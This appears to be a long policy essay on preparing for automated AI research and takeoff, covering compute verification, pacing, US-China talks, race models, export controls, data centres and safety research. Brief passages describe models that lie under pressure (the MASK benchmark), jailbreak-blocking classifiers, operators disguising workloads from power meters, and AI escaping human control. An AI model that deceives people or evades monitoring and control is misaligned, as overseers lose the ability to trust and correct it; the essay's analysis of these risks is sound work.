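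Power metering might reveal some of that missing work, because busy chips use electricity whether or not anyone records what they are doing. Training a model and answering customers' questions also draw power in different patterns. Early evidence suggests that the two may be easy to tell apart if the operator isn't trying to hide anything, but a dishonest operator could run dummy work to disguise the pattern. A meter is simple to install because it needs no change to the chips.

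A more serious weakness for anyone worried about takeoff is that metering may not distinguish an AI agent doing research from a chatbot answering customers, because both run a finished model and may use power in much the same way. A company could appear to have moved its computers from research to customer service while thousands of automated researchers kept working.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but they are still far too slow for leading models. An earlier set of prizes, worth more than $4 million in total, led to speedups in the underlying cryptography that averaged between 2.3 and 11.3 times, depending on the category.

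These methods work only on data centres that inspectors know about. To find the others, intelligence agencies would have to use satellite images, heat measurements and records of chip sales. If governments want an agreement in 2027, the agencies will probably have to do most of the checking.

### A field of about fifty people

Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. Ten more would enlarge the field by a fifth, so this is one of the areas where a small effort can make a difference. The field is also short of equipment. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

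"No-regret and robust preparation for an uncertain AI takeoff" proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set goals, pay research teams and share hardware. The consortium would offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying a disguised workload from its power use. It would also run a larger contest in which each team gets a small data centre and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win money for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This should expose weak methods early, though the contestants could not match a real intelligence agency.

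The consortium would then coordinate a pilot data centre that combines the successful methods, to test whether they work together at a reasonable cost. American leadership might make other countries suspicious of the results. Fist and colleagues accept this risk because they think speed matters more than international support at this stage.

If AI stalls, most of the money spent on verification research is lost, though companies might still use the technology to prove to one another that they are not training models on dangerous virology data. If takeoff is soon and fast, the methods will probably not be ready. They are most useful if takeoff is slow enough for researchers to finish the work and governments to negotiate. Verification research is therefore low-regret. It also does little to speed up the AI race, since tools such as better power meters do not make models more capable.

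### Preparing to slow down, and slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" AI, which means deliberately managing how fast it advances. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

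The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Research on power meters doesn't delay medicines or close companies. A slowdown could delay useful products and discoveries, so it needs a much stronger justification. In lectures in late 2026, Christiano said that we should probably slow down already, until we have the security and governance to slow down later, when it matters most.

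The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from that research, for example into safety research or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

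One possible threshold for cyber risk is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another might be based on how quickly models improve. CAISI would draft the guidelines in advance, and if a threshold were crossed, officials would consider a response but would not have to make one. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. A lot of computing power could be shifted away from developing new models, because the leading companies now use more for that than for serving the public.

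Fist and colleagues acknowledge that one part of the proposal, a rule allowing one kind of training only for safety research, may be impossible to verify even in principle. Inspectors could more easily check that computers were running approved products for customers, though measuring power use alone would not be enough. An international agreement might therefore have to use cruder limits than the Institute for Progress would like, such as a cap on all large training runs.

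### Will a government misuse the option?

Supporters see these preparations as a way to give up little now and keep the option of restricting later. Suppose the government in the invented regret table gives up two points to prepare and restricts only in the two early futures. It then scores 58, 18, −2 and −2, from soon and fast through to late and slow, compared with 60, 20, −10 and −40 for restricting now. This assumes that its signposts work and that restricting later is as effective as restricting now.

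Critics doubt that the government would show such restraint. If there is an even chance that it restricts anyway when takeoff is late and slow, the expected score in that case falls from −2 to −22. Some also fear a much worse result than losing a few decades of useful products. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that even a successful global moratorium should worry people because it would require a global government. Leicht argues that whoever holds the best AI systems could entrench their control by using them to watch rivals and monitor chip use.

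In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi grants that pacing requires some group of people to be able to make collective decisions about AI, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He proposes working out the best way to do it. Fist and Khan add that doing nothing is also dangerous, because frightened politicians may impose something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

Leicht's account of recent American policy also weakens the case for leaving the tools unbuilt. He describes officials asking to be involved in security decisions, and companies agreeing, although no law backed the request. If governments can already get much of what they want by asking, a lack of verification technology will not stop them. How the technology is designed matters more than whether it exists, because a device that reports only whether an agreement has been broken is much harder to misuse than one that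 lets officials see everything a company does.

### When computing power piles up

Another objection to a pause is that if companies keep buying chips while a government limits their training, they can use all the extra computing power at once when the limit ends. For example, if the computing power available for training triples each year and a ban on larger training runs lasts two years, the largest run can then grow ninefold in a single step instead of threefold each year.

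Better methods could make the jump larger. Fist and colleagues say training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. Two more years at that rate would turn the ninefold increase into the equivalent of a 900-fold one. A pause that also restricted research would presumably slow these gains, but it would be harder for inspectors to enforce.

Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. This reply does not help the Institute for Progress much, because its version of pacing would let companies keep using the chips to serve customers and later move them back to research. A better answer is to raise the limit in steps, so that nobody makes the whole jump at once. The worst case is then a sudden collapse of the pause, perhaps because one country cheats or a new president withdraws. Reliable verification would make cheating less likely.

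Progress without a pause may not be smooth either. Fist and Khan cannot rule out that automated research would produce jumps as large as Claude Mythos every week or even every day. One large jump after two years of preparation might be safer than that. If takeoff would otherwise be slow, the extra jump is a real drawback with less to offset it. These concerns bear on when to use the option to pause and how to end a pause, because research on security and verification does not itself cause computing power to accumulate.

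### Washington and Beijing since September

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement from early September in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

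On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

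Before the summit, Fist and colleagues had suggested that the countries use the talks to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research and to discuss which verification methods each would accept. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent in 2024, when they signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

Talks take few resources, and a channel for reporting incidents could be useful in any of the four futures. The channel could start working at once, because a government can report an accident without letting anyone inspect its data centres. Limits on research are much harder to agree on while neither side can check whether the other is complying. Talks about these limits could still help engineers, who need to know what an agreement might require before they can build the equipment to verify it.

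## Checking measures that may speed up a race

While American and Chinese officials discuss managing AI risks together, Congress is considering tighter limits on the chipmaking machines that China can buy. Supporters think the limits would give the United States more time to be careful, but critics think they would make China hurry. If the critics are right, the limits would have a race cost, which is the harm a measure does by leading rival companies or states to move faster or take less care.

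A measure can speed up a race in several ways. It can make winning more valuable, such as by letting the winner shut the loser out of the chip market. It can look hostile, as when a government loses a supplier and concludes that its rival wants to keep it weak. It can free a rival's resources, since a company that copies another's published safety method can spend the savings on a bigger model. It can also advance AI directly, as a data centre does when a company trains models there.

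Nobody has measured these effects well, so much of the argument relies on simple mathematical models.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

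Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means ability matters much more than cutting corners. For three cases, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

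If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, each team chooses 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Neither team gains by cutting its safety a little further. A cut of 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* = 0.75, so the cut gains 0.005. But the team would win half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which costs it the same 0.005.

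If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk because they have little other hope of winning. The overall chance of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise. In the example it is 50 per cent.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the gap Δ between the two best teams decides the matter. The leader chooses

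*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop enough precautions to overtake. When the two capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is below *e*. For a larger *μ*, the formula has an additional term, (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), which brings the average in the example to 52 per cent.

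| Chance of disaster when *μ* = 1.5 | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The leader's average margin also shrinks. Enmity adds to the danger by making defeat worse for the losers. Knowing where the teams stand adds to it too, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take many precautions without losing its lead.

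With low enmity, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own (see the last row of the table). Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because a weak team is then very unlikely to win.

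### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that every precaution slows its developer down. In practice, caution may help a company compete if an accident would lose it customers. The teams also choose their level of safety only once, so a leader cannot pause later and a government cannot intervene. The percentages therefore don't indicate the real chance of disaster, though the effects of enmity and a narrow lead are plausible even under looser assumptions.

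The reporting and verification described earlier need not reveal who is ahead, which is the knowledge that does harm in the model. An inspector could be limited to reporting whether a company is keeping its promises, and a confidential report to a regulator doesn't show rivals how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements that would let teams be safer than they are at the model's equilibrium, and such agreements are hard to trust without inspection.

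A newer RAND model concentrates on why countries race at all. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a careful approach and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country takes the faster approach, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing a fast one has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. Each country will race whatever the other does if

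(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, so the left side is 18. If *c* is 10, both countries race and each expects 60, instead of the 70 each would expect if both stayed careful. If *c* is 25, neither gains by racing while the other stays careful, but each will still race if it expects the other to. A measure that widened the gap between *A* and *B* from 60 to 100 would raise the left side to 30, and each would again gain by racing even if the other stayed careful.

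Timing matters too. In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*. If they must stick to one approach, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is the return from ordinary AI progress while both are careful, and *F* is the return to a country that speeds up alone. Suppose *c* is again 10 and *C* exceeds *F* by 2. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 8 and caution breaks down. If the chance is 10 per cent, the left side is about 0.9 and caution can last. Race costs are therefore likely to be highest when both governments think takeoff is near. The example relies on careful development paying better in the meantime, which many companies would dispute.

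Abraham and colleagues list many things that could change their results, such as a country that gains by coming second and copying, or rivals that disagree about the danger.

### Export controls on chips and the tools to make them

The United States restricts sales to China of its best AI chips and some of the machines used to make them. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three further measures. The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The MATCH Act mainly targets immersion lithography machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes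 most of them. At the start of December, Congress had not yet decided whether to include the MATCH Act in the final bill.

The main argument for stricter controls, made by Fist and colleagues, is that computing power is the only input to AI that governments can withhold for long. They estimate that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. Chinese companies make up much of the difference by buying approved chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling chips, ordering from foreign chip factories through intermediaries, and renting chips abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

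Fist and colleagues think tighter controls could raise the tenfold advantage to well over a hundredfold. That would add only "several months" to a lead they put at about eight months. According to an industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones would add about seven more. If "several" means six, the total is about 21 months, so a lead of more than two years also requires building American data centres faster.

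Some critics think the controls have already failed. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article, says the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite stringent controls. It also argues that the economic benefits go to the country that spreads AI through its industries first, and that China is probably ahead in doing so. But the shorter lead is weak evidence that controls can't work, because the best Chinese model may have depended on chips that the controls didn't cover.

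The dispute over chipmaking machines is about a longer period. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, argues for a ban. China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade. Estimates in the same discussion put the American stock in late 2026 at the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips and China's at about a million, with access to almost another million in foreign data centres. A ban might preserve the American advantage into the 2030s.

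Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* answers that a ban would do much wider damage. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not make more without new machines. ASML earned 19 per cent of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, and such sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

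The same article reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent now. Controls probably contributed to that, but China wanted its own toolmakers anyway. China has still not caught up in chips. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips on a Chinese wafer work, compared with the usual 80, so a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks that Chinese firms can't make the circuits any smaller with their present machines.

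The two kinds of control therefore affect self-sufficiency differently. A ban on chip sales alone gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and still lets them import the machines they need to supply it. A ban on machines slows those chipmakers for some years, but it gives Chinese toolmakers a protected home market instead.

It is harder to judge how much controls increase hostility. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the addition of the three bills to the defence bill a new escalation in the technology rivalry. In past trade disputes, the Chinese government has retaliated by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The ChinaTalk discussion suggests that a gradual restriction is less likely to provoke another such crisis. A leader in Beijing might still think it better to act early if the gap will only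 widen.

In the formula Δ/*e*, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if enmity grows more slowly than the lead. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. If export controls double the gap and nothing else changes, the leader can choose complete safety. If they also double enmity, its safety stays at 0.6. The closest rival of a leading American company may also be another American company, and export controls do not widen that gap. American companies would need some way to slow down together for the controls to make them more cautious.

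Limits on chip sales and cloud rental can take effect within months, so they probably do more good than harm in both early futures, provided someone uses the extra time. A ban on chipmaking machines is most useful if takeoff is soon and slow. If takeoff is soon and fast, a machine that ASML did not deliver in 2027 would have made almost no chips before takeoff ended, but the ban would still have angered Beijing when that was most dangerous. In the two late futures, the harm from a faster race probably outweighs the benefit of either kind of control, because China would have decades to replace what it could not buy, and the hostility between the two countries would last just as long.

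### Power stations, data centres and chip factories

Clark put chip manufacturing and electricity generation on his early list of no-regret actions. Fist and colleagues also want more electricity and data centres, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. They cite a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. A single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by then. China generated about as much electricity as the United States in 2010 and now generates more than twice as much. In 2025 it added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

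These figures suggest that American companies can get chips but may struggle to power them, while Chinese companies have the reverse problem. New American power stations would therefore probably extend the United States' lead without directly helping China. They would not change the gaps between American companies, because all of them could train larger models sooner. If the danger comes mainly from the race among those companies, the new power stations would speed up that race without making it safer.

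Supporters can reply that electricity is useful whatever happens to AI. A power line serving a data centre in 2035 can serve homes, factories and electric cars if the data centre closes. The data centre's chips, by contrast, will be obsolete within years, and its building is hard to put to other uses. To protect other customers, Fist and colleagues would make data-centre developers pay for the grid upgrades they need and contribute to an insurance pool, which would cover the cost if a company never built its promised data centre. They also propose letting new power stations and data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut back when the grid is congested.

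That last idea matters because a new transmission project in the United States takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. If takeoff is both soon and fast, lines begun now would be finished too late to speed it up or to power defences. Flexible connections could add power sooner, but they could also speed up a race sooner.

Chip factories have a stronger link to security. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a war or blockade could cut off the supply. Factories elsewhere would make the supply less fragile and perhaps each side less anxious about who controls the island. However, they would add to the world's total computing power. If the United States depended less on Taiwan, Beijing might also doubt that Washington would defend the island.

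Many Americans object to data centres for reasons that have little to do with takeoff. Fist and colleagues report that a large majority in a Gallup poll opposed having one nearby, and that opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first three months of 2026. New York paused permits for the largest new data centres, and Texas stopped approving new grid connections until it had completed an audit. Instead of bans, Fist and colleagues suggest zones that communities could join in return for guaranteed benefits, such as tax revenue or school funding. The zones might reduce the backlash, but they would not make new data centres any less likely to speed up a race, because the companies would still get their computing power.

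Building data centres looks worst in a late and fast takeoff like the 2052 scenario, in which they already exist when a small team finds its new method. If somebody still had to build 10 gigawatts of them, governments would get several years of warning. Decades of construction will have removed that last natural delay, so the harm from speeding up the race clearly outweighs the gain. The same is true in a soon and fast takeoff, at least for data centres that open in time to train the systems involved.

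If takeoff is soon and slow, electricity and chips are among the limits on progress. Increasing their supply brings benefits forward but shortens the time available for preparation, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how well governments use that time. If takeoff is late and slow, or AI stalls, expanding the grid is a good investment, but building data centres may not be. A government that wants a robust measure could therefore fund transmission lines that serve everyone and leave data centres to private investors.

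### Safety research that makes models more useful

Some safety research also improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, partly so that people could teach a machine goals they could not write down.

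Training with human feedback turned out to be commercially valuable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money and talent into AI. Critics therefore count human feedback as safety research that made the race worse.

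Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the research did not speed companies up much, because they would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. If they had not found any, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and the eventual jump would have been more abrupt. He also argued that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge.

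The first of these claims is the most important and the hardest to check. Developers can get part of the same benefit by training a model on examples of good answers, without any comparisons, so it is wrong to credit human feedback with all of ChatGPT's success. But even a speedup of a few months matters if one expects takeoff in 2027. Human feedback also has limited value for safety, because it rewards answers that people like, which are not always true, and it becomes less reliable when people can no longer tell good work from bad.

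In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared how dozens of language models ranked on various safety tests with how they ranked on general ability. They measured general ability by using a statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce each model's scores on ordinary ability tests to a single number. The two rankings matched closely for many of the safety tests, including popular tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety. Other tests did not follow this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test that counts knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

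The study measured tests, not research projects, so a high correlation does not show that work on truthfulness makes models more capable, and a project could have spillovers even if the correlation is low. Funders of safety research can still use the study to ask whether a problem would shrink anyway as models improved. If so, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

Later work supports the distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model neutrally what it believes, then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so progress in AI would not fix dishonesty by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filters that cut the success rate of automated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent.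 Running a model with the filters took about 24 per cent more computing power, which makes it more expensive without making it more capable.

Even research of that kind can speed up a race, because a company with good filters can release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have withheld. That is often a reasonable use of safety research, as long as the company doesn't use up the entire safety margin.

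If takeoff is soon and fast, research that mainly makes models more obedient and useful probably does more harm than good. It would speed up the race and bring takeoff slightly closer, while relying on human judgement that fails once the systems are far ahead of people. If takeoff is slow, whether soon or late, the benefit is larger because researchers have time to build better methods on the first ones and everyone benefits from useful products. If takeoff is late and fast, the result depends on whether the methods still work on whatever new kind of AI causes it. Research on honesty or hidden goals speeds up the race less and is probably worthwhile in all four futures, though some of it will be out of date in the late ones.

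### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race, whatever course AI takes. Most arguments about the harms of a race assume instead that a country must choose between winning it and slowing it down. Under the rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack or a crisis could not easily disrupt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that no opponent would expect to gain by using them.

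The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack might destroy its ability to strike back, so leaders had reason to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both sides had enough weapons that could survive a first strike to make waiting much less dangerous. In a RAND podcast (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare progress toward AGI to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river. They think governments have little control over the speed of the water and should work on keeping the boat upright.

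The RAND model of the two countries helps explain why this could work. If the loser of the race can withstand whatever the winner does, the difference between *A* and *B* is smaller. In the earlier example, reducing that difference from 60 to 30 lowers the left side of the inequality from 18 to 9, which is less than the *c* of 10. Racing would no longer be worthwhile whatever the other side did, even though neither government had restricted anyone's research.

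*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, supports the concern about conflict. In its simplest game, the United States and China would grow most if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons" and the chance to strike first make the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as AI that nobody controls.

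In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. This goes further than Rideout does, because both governments would have to exercise restraint. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues to people who still want to win that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive strategy.

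Rideout does little to speed up a race when it consists of backup power, spare parts and well-protected data centres. Weapons that counter an opponent's weapons are more likely to speed one up, because Beijing may not be able to tell a defensive AI system from an offensive one and may respond by building more of its own. The nuclear precedent is mixed, since the superpowers' arsenals became survivable but grew enormously in the process.

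The strategy also does little about AI that escapes human control, because it does not change the pace of development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider loss of control the most likely result of building superintelligence soon. They judge that a race led by the US government would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and a lasting authoritarian regime, and that the present light regulation is hardly better. They want countries to build the ability to halt AI development, and eventually to halt it. Barnett and Scher were already convinced of the danger when they made these judgements, but a reader who shares even part of their concern would want more than Rideout offers.

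Frelinger and Mueller expect the transition to last longer than many people imagine, and their strategy depends on that. Resilience helps in a slow takeoff, whether it begins soon or late, and a country that maintained it for decades would also be better prepared for a late, fast one. If takeoff is soon and fast, new counter-weapons could do more harm by speeding up the race than they do good, because an opponent would know about them before they worked. The superpowers needed more than ten years to make their nuclear forces safe from a first strike.

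## Assembling a package and judging published lists

The checks so far apply to one measure at a time, but a government has to run several at once, with one budget and a limited number of people who understand AI. A measure that passes every check on its own can still be a mistake if it takes experts that a better measure needs.

### From single measures to a package

Suppose a government has $340 million a year to spend and can hire 250 technical experts. The costs of the full testing body and of disease detection are the American estimates given earlier. The other figures are invented.

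| Measure | $ million a year | Experts | Years until it works | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing body | 84 | 180 | 2 | 20 |
| Small testing body | 28 | 60 | 1 | 8 |
| Software patching | 100 | 60 | 1 | 25 (15 without testers) |
| Disease detection | 80 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| Verification research | 40 | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Secure pilot data centre | 50 | 30 | 3 | 8 |

Every measure in the table is worth having. But a government that begins with the full testing body has only 70 experts left. Its best option is then to add disease detection and verification research, for a total benefit of 47. If it sets up the small body instead, it has enough experts for everything else, and the total benefit is 68.

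Without testers, the other four measures would bring 50 points. The small body therefore adds 18 points to the package, although it is worth only 8 alone, because repair teams do better work when testers can tell them which flaws the newest models find. Other measures interfere with each other. Strict secrecy at an AI company weakens whistleblower protection, and tighter export controls may make talks about inspections harder. A government may still want both measures in such a pair, but it should subtract the loss from their combined value.

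Lead times determine what has to start first. To have the whole package working in five years, the government must begin verification research within one year and the pilot data centre within two. Patching could wait four years, but it is useful immediately, so there is no reason to delay it. If takeoff is only two years away, verification and the data centre will both be ready too late, and the package will deliver 48 of its 68 points.

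The package with the small testing body also leaves $42 million unspent and 40 experts unassigned. If the government committed every expert, it would have to take some off other work when a signpost reached its trigger. It could instead lend the spare experts to hospitals or water companies on condition that it can call them back.

### The 23 recommendations

The most detailed published package is the Institute for Progress list of August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, were unsure whether slowing automated research would do more good than harm, so they looked for steps that made sense either way. Each step had to meet five criteria:

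1. It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

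The third criterion resembles the check for what a measure costs if AI stalls, but the word "or" makes it looser. A programme that costs $10 billion and brings $2 billion of clear benefits would satisfy the wording but fail the no-regret test. The fourth protects careful developers from falling behind, but does not cover whether a rival will speed up in response. The fifth covers only the misuse part of the check on misuse and reversal, not whether a later government can undo the measure. None of the criteria concerns lead time, so a transmission line that takes ten years can appear on the same list as a law that works the day it passes.

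None of the checks corresponds to either of the first two criteria. Those criteria protect the AI industry and its customers from needless restrictions, and they probably explain why the long list by Fist and colleagues proposes no limits on research.

| Area | Items | How they fare |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Pass easily |
| Government capacity | 3 | Pass, if the testing centre stays independent |
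| Guidelines for rapid progress | 1 | Passes while the guidelines are voluntary |
| Verification | 6 | Low-regret; most of the money is lost if AI stalls |
| Resilience | 2 | Detection and patching pass; large stockpiles may not |
| Extending the American lead | 7 | Six depend on contested views |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Pass easily |

Four of the six contested items concern China: tighter controls on chipmaking machines, tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train their models on American models' answers, and a registry of chip sales. They pass only if the extra caution they allow outweighs the harm they do by intensifying the race. They also meet the fourth criterion only if American developers are more cautious than Chinese ones, which Fist and colleagues do not try to show.

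The other two items, more electricity and more data centres, look like ordinary good policy to someone who expects steady economic growth from AI, but not to someone who fears a faster takeoff or expects AI demand to disappoint. The case for the remaining item in the area, protecting model weights from theft, depends much less on these disagreements, at least when it consists of guidelines and one pilot.

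The items are also linked, and some support each other. For example, export controls make copying less useful, because a small model learns less from a large model's answers than a bigger one would. But seven of the 23 titles assign work to CAISI, which was in poor shape by November. If the centre fails, the guidelines, the verification consortium and the prizes are all at risk. A government following this list should therefore fix the centre first, or assign some of its work elsewhere.

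Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomed the recommendations because they would give countries, especially the United States, more options. That fairly describes what most of them would provide.

### Plan A

A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had published a plan that is far from low-regret. *AI 2040* is a scenario of what the group's members think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the four principles of "Plan A" in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026): buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely so that nobody has a monopoly, and keep progress reversible.

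Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The planners think the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the delay cannot last for ever.

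Reversibility is meant to solve the problem of computing power accumulating during a pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal began. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the United States might build its own in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. This would remove much of the danger of a sudden jump, but both governments would have to give a rival the power to destroy their most valuable new industry.

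Change would still feel fast during the delay. In the scenario, economic output roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37.

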